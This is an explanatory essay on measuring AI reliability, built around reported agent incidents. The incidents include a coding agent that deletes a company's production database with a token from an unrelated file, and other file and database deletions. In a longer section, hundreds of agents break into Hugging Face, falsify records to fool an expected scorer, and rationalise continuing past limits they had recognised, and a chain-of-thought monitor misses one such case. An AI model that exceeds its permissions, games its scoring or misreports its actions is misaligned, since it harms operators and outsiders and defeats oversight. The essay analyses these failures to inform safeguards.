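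This is a prediction, and Hochstein's main evidence for it is the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents got past security controls in ways that would have seemed unreasonable in a human colleague. The post also mentions Air France flight 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX, where complex automation contributed to fatal crashes without any language model. So the danger isn't unique to AI, but an agent with broad permissions can intervene in many more ways than an autopilot. The engineers who dealt with the CrowdStrike outage had the advantage that the faulty file stayed the same while they worked on it.

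### The view that AI adds little new

Several programmers in the Hacker News discussion objected that software has never been as dependable as the essay implied. One recalled that faulty drivers, the programs that control hardware, used to crash whole computers several times a week. Another had often seen attempted bug fixes make the code worse. A third described a program that crashes when someone types an apostrophe in a name, so the office keeps a note about it on the receptionist's monitor.

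Fixing the 21st value prevents that fault from recurring, but it doesn't prevent other companies from sending out other bad updates. Hetzner (2024) reported in *CrowdStrike CSO blasts own failure as stock plummets* that the July 2024 outage was the second worldwide outage with CrowdStrike's founder, George Kurtz, at its centre.

Someone on this side of the argument might say that making mistakes doesn't by itself make assistants uniquely dangerous, and the outage supports this. It failed to meet most of the conditions that make a vending machine's errors tolerable. The losses had no practical limit, the failures were not independent, and repairs took days. But the failure was obvious, and engineers knew the cause within days. The discussion also contains evidence that conventional software improves with use. The programmer who gave the apostrophe example works on industrial machinery. When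 a 30-year-old machine stops working, they look for a worn switch or a crushed cable, because the code has been right for decades. Assistants don't have a record like that yet, and a model that its developer replaces every few months has little time to build one.

### How to show that a failure is rare

The 119 clean conversations in Zhao's billing example follow from a general rule. For n independent tests, the highest failure rate p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is the solution of

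(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is approximately p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n clean tests, a company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. The table shows how many clean tests this requires, and how long they would take at 1,000 a day.

| Claimed failure rate | Clean tests needed | Time at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
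| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 7 hours |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 days |
| Below 1 in a million | 3 million | 8 years |
| Below 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 8,200 years |

If one test failed, the company would need about 4.7 million tests instead of 3 million to support a claim that the failure rate is less than one in a million.

The tests must also resemble future use, which they didn't before the CrowdStrike outage. Suppose someone had counted every machine that loaded the earlier pattern files as a separate test. If 8.5 million machines had done so without crashing, the rule would have put the failure rate below 1 in 2.8 million. But the tests weren't independent, because the machines had all received the same files. None of those files had a specific pattern in the 21st position, while the July file that caused the outage did.

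Aviation has the best-known target for rare failures, about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing by the rule of three that a system meets this target would take three billion flight hours without such a failure, or 34 years with 10,000 aircraft flying day and night. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, concluded that testing alone could not show that software met such a target.

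They considered whether engineers could extrapolate from a program's improvement as they remove its bugs. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs with one bug removed and on fewer than 0.1% with six removed. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target with 23 removed. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take an expected 340,000 years of testing.

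Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. With one input a second, that is roughly one failure in 90 million hours. If the failures are not independent, the rate could be as high as one failure in 100 hours. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. People working on the same problem make similar mistakes, and language models do too.

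Ordinary testing also cannot establish that the versions are independent enough. If they fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably reveal no shared failure. Littlewood agrees in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest".

Engineers therefore have to rely partly on reasoning about a program's design. For example, the check that CrowdStrike added prevents the program from reading past the end of the list, whatever the file contains. Such reasoning reveals much less about a language model, because nobody can work out from the model's billions of internal numbers how it will respond to every request. It does work for the conventional software around a model. If that software has no faults and gives an agent no way to delete a file, no request can make the agent delete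 it.

The essay *AI demands unprecedented reliability* argues that even a perfect record is not enough, because what people have observed so far is a tiny part of what AI systems will encounter. It calls for stricter standards than any past technology has met. The rule of three suggests that nobody could verify such standards by testing. A reply to the essay offers a more practical idea from nuclear engineering. Builders can shape the concrete floor under a reactor so that, if the fuel melts through every other defence, it separates into masses too small to sustain a chain reaction. The floor doesn't make a meltdown less likely, but it is simple and limits the harm.

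### Human drivers and Waymo's cars

People can be extremely reliable by this kind of measure. In *Humans are very reliable agents*, alyssavance (2022) roughly estimated that American drivers make a fatal error about once in 10 billion decisions, based on about one road death per 100 million miles and an assumed 100 decisions per mile. The post compared this with the best text-generation models of the time, which failed about 3 times in 100,000 on a safety test.

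People who replied mostly questioned what the figure measures. One pointed out that drivers don't make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile, because they can correct most wrong decisions. Another gave some of the credit to the engineers who design roads and vehicles. A third said the steering wheel also helps, and described tests in which drivers steered more precisely with a joystick but crashed more, because it was easier to make an extreme movement by accident.

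These objections are right, and they fit the distinction between frequency and severity. If a driver made a real mistake every ten miles (an invented figure), only one mistake in 10 million would be fatal. Most of the reliability would then come from the chance to correct mistakes and from roads that leave room for error. An assistant that can send a payment but not recall it has no chance to correct a mistaken one. One commenter defended the original comparison, arguing that if people are more reliable than AI within the existing system, it doesn't matter how much of that is due to the system. That is a fair reason not to simply put an AI into a person's job, but it also suggests that changing the job could make the AI safe enough.

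The replies also differed on which drivers to use as the standard. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting, so an attentive driver does much better than average. But if a company replaced every driver, it would replace the bad ones too, so the average would be the right comparison.

In 2022, the post described self-driving cars as stuck in testing. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports that by June 2026 its cars had covered about 271 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Its system learned much of its driving from data and is allowed to control a car among pedestrians. The company counts crashes regardless of who was at fault and compares them with the number expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The last two columns of the table are calculated from its published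 figures.

| Kind of crash | Reduction | Expected of human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | about 58 | about 3 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | about 435 | about 78 |

An earlier analysis, Waymo (2026), covered 220 million miles and also found 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury. Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review, but notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance and that catastrophic crashes are rare in the data.

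Deaths are so rare that a record of 271 million miles is too short to settle whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer of them. Even if nobody had died over that distance, the rule of three would put the 95% upper limit at one death per 90 million miles, slightly worse than the national average of one per 100 million. The evidence that the cars cause or suffer fewer serious injuries is strong.

Waymo's record is good evidence that a learned system can be trusted with dangerous permissions, at least in a narrow job. Miles are easy to count, there are human drivers to compare with, and the company decides where the cars may go. Few assistants have all these advantages, because their users can ask for almost anything. Waymo's record also covers several years of changing software, so it is not a test of the version now on the road. Since the cars share software, a bad update could affect many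 of them at once. A count of separate crashes is little help in estimating that risk, just as CrowdStrike's successful updates in March and April gave no sign of the July outage.

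## The deletion of PocketOS's production database

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent working on a test version of that software deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers relied on. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, did not know that the agent could reach the live data, whereas Waymo decides where its cars may drive.

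Crane described the incident about 30 hours later in a long post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, which hosted the database, gave its side in a blog post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on the main events.

### What happened on 24 April

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. A separate company, Anysphere, developed Cursor, so *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) is wrong to describe it as "operated by Anthropic". Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time the data had been recovered (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026).

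Crane had given the agent a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for trying out changes. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning its login details were not the ones the system expected. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a unit of storage on Railway) without asking Crane what to do.

To do this, the agent needed an access token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task and used it in a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. Railway's system then deleted the volume, which held the production data, without requiring confirmation.

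Crane writes that he created the token himself to add and remove PocketOS's web domains. He did not realise that it could also delete volumes, and says he would never have stored it if he had known.

The deletion took nine seconds. Crane was watching his screen at the time, and he told Aquino (2026) that he then started getting texts because systems were going down. Aquino's *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* also reports that the volume had the same name in staging and production, which may have contributed to the mistake.

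The deletion also destroyed the backups that Crane knew about, because Railway stored them in the same volume as the data. The most recent copy he could use was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms no longer had any record of those customers. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

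### How the data came back

Crane wrote his post before he knew whether Railway could recover the data. On 27 April, he announced that it had, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or a natural disaster. Abdelwahab explains that the agent's request had made the ordinary backups look unavailable on Railway's website. For more than 30 hours, Railway could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

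Later summaries often repeat the first version. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage. The 30-hour figure seems to be the time between the deletion and Crane's post. By then his customers were working again from the old backup, though with large gaps in their records.

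PocketOS was also lucky that the agent deleted a whole volume. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer who had accidentally deleted data from inside a database asked for the same recovery. The reply was that these were "two very different scenarios", because Railway keeps snapshots to reverse the deletion of a whole volume. If the agent had emptied the database but left the volume in place, Crane might not have got the data back.

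Railway already knew of the danger. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread about a volume that another customer lost on 13 April, a Railway employee explained that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion only if they made it on Railway's website. But according to Crane, Railway's chief executive reacted to the news about PocketOS by saying that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible".

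### What set the probability and what set the size

At least five things contributed to the loss. The table shows whether each mainly affected the likelihood or the size of the loss, and whether a careless employee or a faulty script could have caused the same harm in the same way.

| Cause | Mainly affected | Possible without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrongly assumed that the deletion would affect only staging | Probability | Yes, a person can make the same assumption and a script can contain the wrong volume ID |
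| It went beyond its task and used a token from an unrelated file | Probability | An employee might do this, but a script would not unless someone had programmed it to |
| The token gave access to the whole Railway account | Size | Yes |
| The API deleted at once, without confirmation | Both | Yes |
| The ordinary backups were in the same volume as the data | Size | Yes |

Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a volume in one session in 10,000, and losing the production database costs $500,000 (both figures are invented). The expected loss is $50 per session. A model that made the mistake half as often would reduce that to $25. If the token had worked only in staging, the same mistake might have cost $100 in labor to rebuild the test copy, and the expected loss would be one cent per session with no improvement in the model.

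The token affected the probability of the loss as well as its size, because the agent could not have deleted the volume without one. A request for confirmation makes a loss less likely because someone can refuse. With a delay before deletion, someone can still reverse the deletion, which makes the loss smaller.

Crane emphasises that he was using the best model on sale and had written safety rules for it. These precautions should have made the deletion less likely, but they could not limit how much the agent was able to destroy. The rule that the agent later quoted prohibited destructive "git commands" unless the user asked for them. Its intention was obvious, but its literal wording did not cover deleting a Railway volume, because git is a program for tracking versions of files. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advice, and that enforcement has to come from the systems an agent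 connects to.

Crane says that nobody could limit what a Railway token was able to do. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway, says that tokens could be restricted to one project or even one environment, but concedes that Railway's process made the broadest kind the easiest to create. Both may be right, since most of the limits Abdelwahab lists concern where a token works rather than which actions it allows. PocketOS's web domains were presumably part of its production system, so a token for managing them would have needed access to production and might still have been able to delete the volume there.

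### Whether an employee or a script could have done it

Abdelwahab writes that the agent "got the same answer a CI job would have", meaning an automatic script that tests and releases code. Such a script with the wrong volume ID typed into it would have destroyed the same data just as quickly. An employee using the API would have had no more protection, though one using Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Railway has since extended this delay to the API.

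So three of the five causes were ordinary weaknesses in system design, which large companies have too. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud deleted the systems of a fund worth $124 billion. Copies in other regions did not help, and the fund kept its data only because it had a backup with another company.

A script or an employee would have been less likely to search for a token and use it as the agent did. A script performs the steps that somebody wrote for it. An employee who ran into a login problem might look for another password, but most would hesitate before using one from an unrelated file to delete something. Abdelwahab adds that people understand the difference between staging and production, and that they stop and ask for help after a mistake, whereas agents tend to carry on. Railway has an interest in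 emphasizing this difference, and people do sometimes delete the wrong database. Even so, the argument that an employee could have done the same is much stronger about the size of the loss than about its probability. PocketOS could have employed careful staff for years without anyone discovering what the token could do.

### Three similar cases

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported on X that an agent from the coding company Replit had deleted a live database with records of about 1,200 executives during a trial. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones. The case is fairly well documented because the user and the company agree on the central facts.

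A case from July 2026 involved Claude Opus 5, a newer model than the one at PocketOS. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) recounts a developer's post on Reddit. The developer had connected the agent directly to a website's live database and allowed it to run commands. The agent used a tool that compares two versions of a database's structure. The tool needs a "shadow" database that it can wipe and rebuild, and the agent gave it the live database for this purpose.

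All 22 tables were reset, and two disappeared because the instructions for rebuilding the database were out of date. The site was a personal project, and the developer could recover most of the content from backups and other sources. A confirmation prompt might not have prevented this, since a person could easily approve a command that appears only to compare things.

The third case became public in September 2026. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had "allegedly" deleted 48,218 of a developer's working files in 103 seconds. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The test environment contained 614 junctions, which look like folders in Windows but point to folders elsewhere. When the agent cleaned up the test environment,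 it followed the junctions and deleted the originals.

The agent was supposed to delete only about 7,300 of the roughly 55,550 files it deleted. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that it also destroyed the stored versions the developer could have used to restore the rest. In this case the agent was doing its assigned task, and a badly written clean-up script could have made the same mistake.

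| Case | What the agent deleted | Recovery | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A live database | Restored | The user's posts, confirmed by Replit |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A production database and its ordinary backups | Apparently complete | The founder's post, confirmed by Railway |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 22 tables of a personal website | Mostly possible | One Reddit post |
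| 48,000 files, September 2026 | Working files and their stored versions | Not possible from the project's own history | One Reddit post, since deleted |

The last two cases are plausible in their technical detail, but several news articles about one post count as one source. Developers can also blame the wrong program. One reported on GitHub that Claude Code kept destroying unsaved work, then found that the cause was one of their own tools running on the same computer.

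In all four cases, the agent could reach live data while doing development work. Calling something a test environment does not protect live data that an agent can reach from it. At PocketOS the agent got through with a forgotten token, and in the 48,000-file case it went through pointers that it mistook for folders.

### Why incident reports cannot give an error rate

Calculating an error rate requires the number of attempts, but incident reports cover only some of the failures. The case of the developer who lost 48,000 files is a partial exception, since InternetUA reports that ten of the agent's 11 tasks went well. But one in 11 would be a poor estimate of the failure rate, because nobody would have written about these tasks if the last one had also gone well.

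For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026), who work for the security company Cyera, collected 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to sort the records and then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system did harm without any outside attacker. Deleted data or code accounted for 65 incidents.

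If agents ran a million sessions in that period, the 188 cases would amount to about one in 5,300 sessions. If they ran a billion, the rate would be about one in 5.3 million. Halamish and Tokarev believe that most incidents never become public, and if only one in 100 did, the second rate would rise to one in 53,000. The collection has no data that would help to choose between these rates.

The companies that run agents can count sessions, but even they do not know how many ended well. Some damage stays hidden for a long time, so a failed session can look like a success. Cyera's collection includes 23 cases of what it calls silent integrity failure, such as invented records that passed for real data or fake test results that concealed broken code.

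The count of 188 is uncertain. Cyera sells data security, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Its three categories of incident add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344, and Halamish and Tokarev do not explain the difference. Several of their examples concern individuals, such as a user whose Windows drive an agent had largely erased. They also state that PocketOS permanently lost some data, though Railway had recovered it a month earlier. The collection is useful for learning what kinds of failure happen. Sixty-five deletions are enough to show that PocketOS was not a freak accident, even if many of the entries are wrong.

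The rise over time is just as hard to interpret. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp increase starting in December. They link the increase to the spread of coding agents in companies. If people use agents 20 times as much and each session becomes half as likely to cause an incident, the number of incidents still grows tenfold.

### The agent's explanation

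Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. It replied that it had guessed instead of checking, had not read Railway's documentation and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane calls this a confession and presents it as proof that the agent knowingly broke its rules. Futurism points out that his account relies heavily on the AI's diagnosis of itself, which makes it "not wholly reliable".

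The agent produced this reply by continuing a conversation that included its rules, a record of its commands and a question that implied it had done something wrong. Such a conversation is likely to continue with a list of broken rules, whatever caused the deletion. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds that agents can be sycophantic, tending to produce what the user seems to want.

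Logs would show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation, and Railway has confirmed the request itself, but no log can confirm the agent's statement in its reply that it guessed. The agent may have treated the volume as uncertain and gone ahead anyway, or it may have taken the volume for a test one from the start, perhaps because the names were identical. A rule against guessing might help in the first case but would do little in the second, because nothing would have indicated to the agent that it was guessing.

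An agent's account can also be wrong about facts. Replit's agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but he tried and the restore worked. Agents do not always apologize too much, either. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

An agent's prompt report of damage is more valuable than its explanation of why the damage happened. Both the Claude Opus 5 agent and the one that deleted 48,000 files told their developers immediately that something had gone wrong, which gave them a chance to stop the work and look for backups. Engineers would learn more about why an agent made a mistake by recreating the situation and running it many times, changing one thing at a time. If giving the two PocketOS volumes different names made the deletions much rarer, that would be better evidence about the cause than anything the agent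 wrote afterwards.

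## OpenAI's agents and the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents worked together over a weekend to break into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had given the agents a test of their hacking skills that did not involve attacking Hugging Face. Many of the agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but continued anyway.

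OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives the company's own account. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside view of how the agents behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, including each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Their conclusions about the agents' motives rest on this written reasoning, which may leave out things that influenced the agents.

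### What happened

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, the agent has to use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve secret data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents away from each other and from the internet. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

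Some of the tasks are impossible, because the named weakness doesn't give access to the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other.

On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help on an internal system that other agents could reach. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and by 13 July about 1,200 of them had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

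The agents quickly worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that an automatic scorer would examine their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. Hundreds of them spent days on ways to deceive the scorer they expected. They built easier versions of the programs they were supposed to attack, and at least 96 falsified parts of their own records, though only in small trials.

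The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. On 10 July, an agent found and shared login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. The next day, agents began extracting data from the company's servers, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board took part. They ran code on 41 of the data-processing units in Hugging Face's live system and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

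Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI did not notice the break-in for about a week. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI made the connection on 20 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

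OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages since May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents doing this during an ExploitGym run, but the staff on duty advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity disabled an internal service. OpenAI fixed the weakness it found and resumed testing on 7 July, the day before the new message board appeared. It now acknowledges that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

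### Why the agents joined in

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their chains of thought when they joined at the busiest time. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or systems that the agents could share | 66 |
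| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

The main reason was to learn about the scorer for about 60 of them, and to find solutions or records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mostly an attempt to understand the scorer rather than to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for answers, but both attribute the attack to the test score.

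The labels are rough, and the investigators had no time to check them carefully. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent in the transcript. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential details. In a comment under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, a reader called these terms extremely restrictive and argued for access like that of air-crash investigators.

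The evidence that agents recognised the limit is stronger, because it appears in many transcripts. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", which excluded Hugging Face. Another wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person and found between three and six, none of which did so.

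### Random errors and goal-directed failures

The agents chose actions because they seemed likely to raise a score, and they pursued the score past a limit they had recognised. Their failure was goal-directed, whereas a vending machine's jam is a random error, in the sense that it has no connection with a goal.

A barrier is better at stopping random errors than at stopping a system that is pursuing the wrong goal. If one of 1,000 doors in a corridor is unlocked, a person who stumbles against a door at random has a 1-in-1,000 chance of falling through, but a person who tries every handle is certain to get out. When Hugging Face rejected some of the agents' requests because they seemed to come from bots, the agents looked for ways around the block. A more capable model makes fewer slips in a long calculation, but it is also more likely to succeed if it is pursuing the wrong goal.

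Multiplying a small error rate by the number of agents gives the right average only if that rate stays the same when the agents can influence each other. Suppose an attack requires three discoveries, and each agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance of making each one (all the figures in this example are invented). A single agent makes all three once in a billion attempts. With 10,000 isolated agents, the chance that any of them makes all three is about 1 in 100,000. If the agents share what they find, each discovery only has to happen once, so the chance is

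(1 − 0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰)³ ≈ 99.99%

If each discovery were ten times rarer, the isolated agents' chance of success would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the agents that share discoveries would still succeed about a quarter of the time.

Wijk and colleagues believe the real agents achieved things as a group that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have achieved alone, although the researchers could not tell how much of the coordination helped. Some agents deliberately ruined their own chances of passing to gain information for the others. Those runs would look like harmless failures in a table of results per agent.

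The number of attackers also depended on how many agents found the message board. If OpenAI had launched 50,000 agents (the real number is not public), 700 attackers would be 1.4% of them. That average would be far from the actual risk for almost every agent, because over 90% of the board's established members joined the attack, while agents that never found the board had no attack to join. A majority vote among the established members would have approved the attack, even though majority voting removed nearly all the slips in the Towers of Hanoi.

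Contact with each other sometimes restrained the agents. One proposed emailing a real researcher to request access to data and asked the others for consent. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security, and the first agent dropped it.

The agents were alike even before they made contact, since most of them ran on the same model. OpenAI traces part of their behaviour to training, in which a model receives rewards for completing tasks. In one case, an agent was supposed to recreate a hidden program but gained access to the original and copied it. It received the reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it thinks they learned from this to cooperate through unofficial channels too.

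### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic's models have also broken into real systems during tests, without any contact between agents. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three such incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and it later found a fourth. According to its prompts, Claude had no internet access, but an outside company that ran the tests had misconfigured them, leaving Claude connected to the internet.

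In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public collection that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and deleted some of its records.

Anthropic at first regarded these cases as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. It withdrew that interpretation in September, after rerunning Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not change the model's actions much, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, given the same computer output without the preceding events,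 were much more likely to judge it real. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it had been reckless.

Anthropic judged the incidents serious, but it found no coordination, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt at concealment. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, falsified records to deceive a scorer, though they seldom tried to deceive people. Anthropic's finding on concealment calls for some caution, because under follow-up questioning Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

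The same reasoning that misled the agent also caused a new monitor that Anthropic tested to miss the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor reads chains of thought after the event, and the model's text led it to treat the systems as simulated. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught this behaviour reliably.

These incidents show how little a single error rate can mean. The three that Anthropic reported in July involved six runs out of 141,006, or one in 23,500. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds, and the total of seven runs is about one in 69 million of those. But when Anthropic recreated the situation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The overall rate was low because the situation was rare, and it would rise if the situation became more common.

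Anthropic had seen milder forms of both problems before. In a business test, Claude Fable 5 found justifications for price-fixing, which it had earlier called unethical. Claude Mythos Preview had recklessly searched for users' credentials, using its access to running programs. Since the incidents, Anthropic has introduced more thorough monitoring and hardened the environments in which it trains and tests its models.

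### Whether such failures are new

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* treats the Hugging Face break-in as a mostly familiar security failure, in which the attacker used known techniques with new speed and autonomy. It recommends long-standing precautions, such as isolating systems that run code and monitoring credentials.

The test conditions support this reading. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents, with the usual safeguards switched off. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software that customers use reduced its models' tendency to break into systems outside the task by more than 99%. Anthropic also believes its own incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated.

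Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten disagreed about whether the break-in was comparable to a fault in a car. One, who thought the real scandal was how little software companies care about security, said that a bent tie rod, a part of the steering, had once sent their car into a wall, and nobody had called that a rebellion. Someone else had already objected to comparisons with cars, arguing that the energy in a car limits the damage it can do, whereas a misbehaving AI system could affect any machine on the internet.

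That objection is good, but the comparison has a bigger problem. A faulty car is a fair comparison for an agent that deletes the wrong folder by accident, but these agents met one barrier after another and kept going. A bent tie rod doesn't send the car toward the wall by another route when the driver steers away. The maximum loss from an ordinary fault depends on what the machine can already reach, but these agents extended their reach as they worked.

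Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that the limited damage is not reassuring. He compares it to early cancer, where a patient should not conclude that the disease is harmless just because the only symptom so far is a mild cough.

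The analogy relies on knowing that cancer usually gets worse. AI models are becoming more capable, but they may also attempt harmful actions less often. In Anthropic's recreation, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. If each attempt could do ten times as much damage, the expected loss would still be nearly four times as high. Alexander is therefore right that one mild case is little evidence about the next, but whether the danger grows depends on whether the damage per attempt rises faster than the rate of attempts falls.

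Goal-directed failure is new compared with the failures of conventional software, but AI researchers have known about it for years. OpenAI points to its own work from a decade ago on reward hacking, in which a system earns a reward without doing the task as intended. Anthropic says that its incidents were more severe than earlier ones but not a new kind of misalignment, the term for behaviour that departs from what developers want. Treating the break-in as a security failure explains how the agents got in, but not why hundreds of them chose to attack. Fixing the weaknesses they used is worthwhile whatever the cause, but a company that did only that would be relying on the agents not to find others.

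### A clean record and limited ability

Anthropic's testing before release did not lead it to expect misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's. Anthropic says it had never tried a hacking task that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that could not be solved within the task's limits, so it had little evidence of how the model would behave in one.

A good safety record can also depend on a model's limited ability, in which case it will not carry over to a more capable model. The chance of harm in a run is the chance that an agent attempts something harmful multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Suppose an agent makes an attempt once in 1,000 runs, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. Harm then occurs once in a million runs, and a company could easily complete 100,000 without any. If the next model makes attempts just as often but succeeds half the time, harm will occur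 once in 2,000 runs. The rule of three would not predict this increase, because the harmless runs tested a model whose attempts usually failed.

Failed attempts are worth counting. On 8 May 2026, one of OpenAI's agents could not complete a spreadsheet task without internet access, so it tried to get access that it was not supposed to have, and failed. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded, partly by using information that they had left for each other. For much of the time between those dates, a count of successful escapes would have been zero.

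## Approval prompts, spending caps and other limits on what an assistant may do

Many coding assistants ask before they act. Claude Code, for example, can show the user a command or file change and wait for approval before carrying it out. If users read these prompts carefully, an assistant could propose harmful commands fairly often without doing much damage, but users approve nearly all the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93%, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

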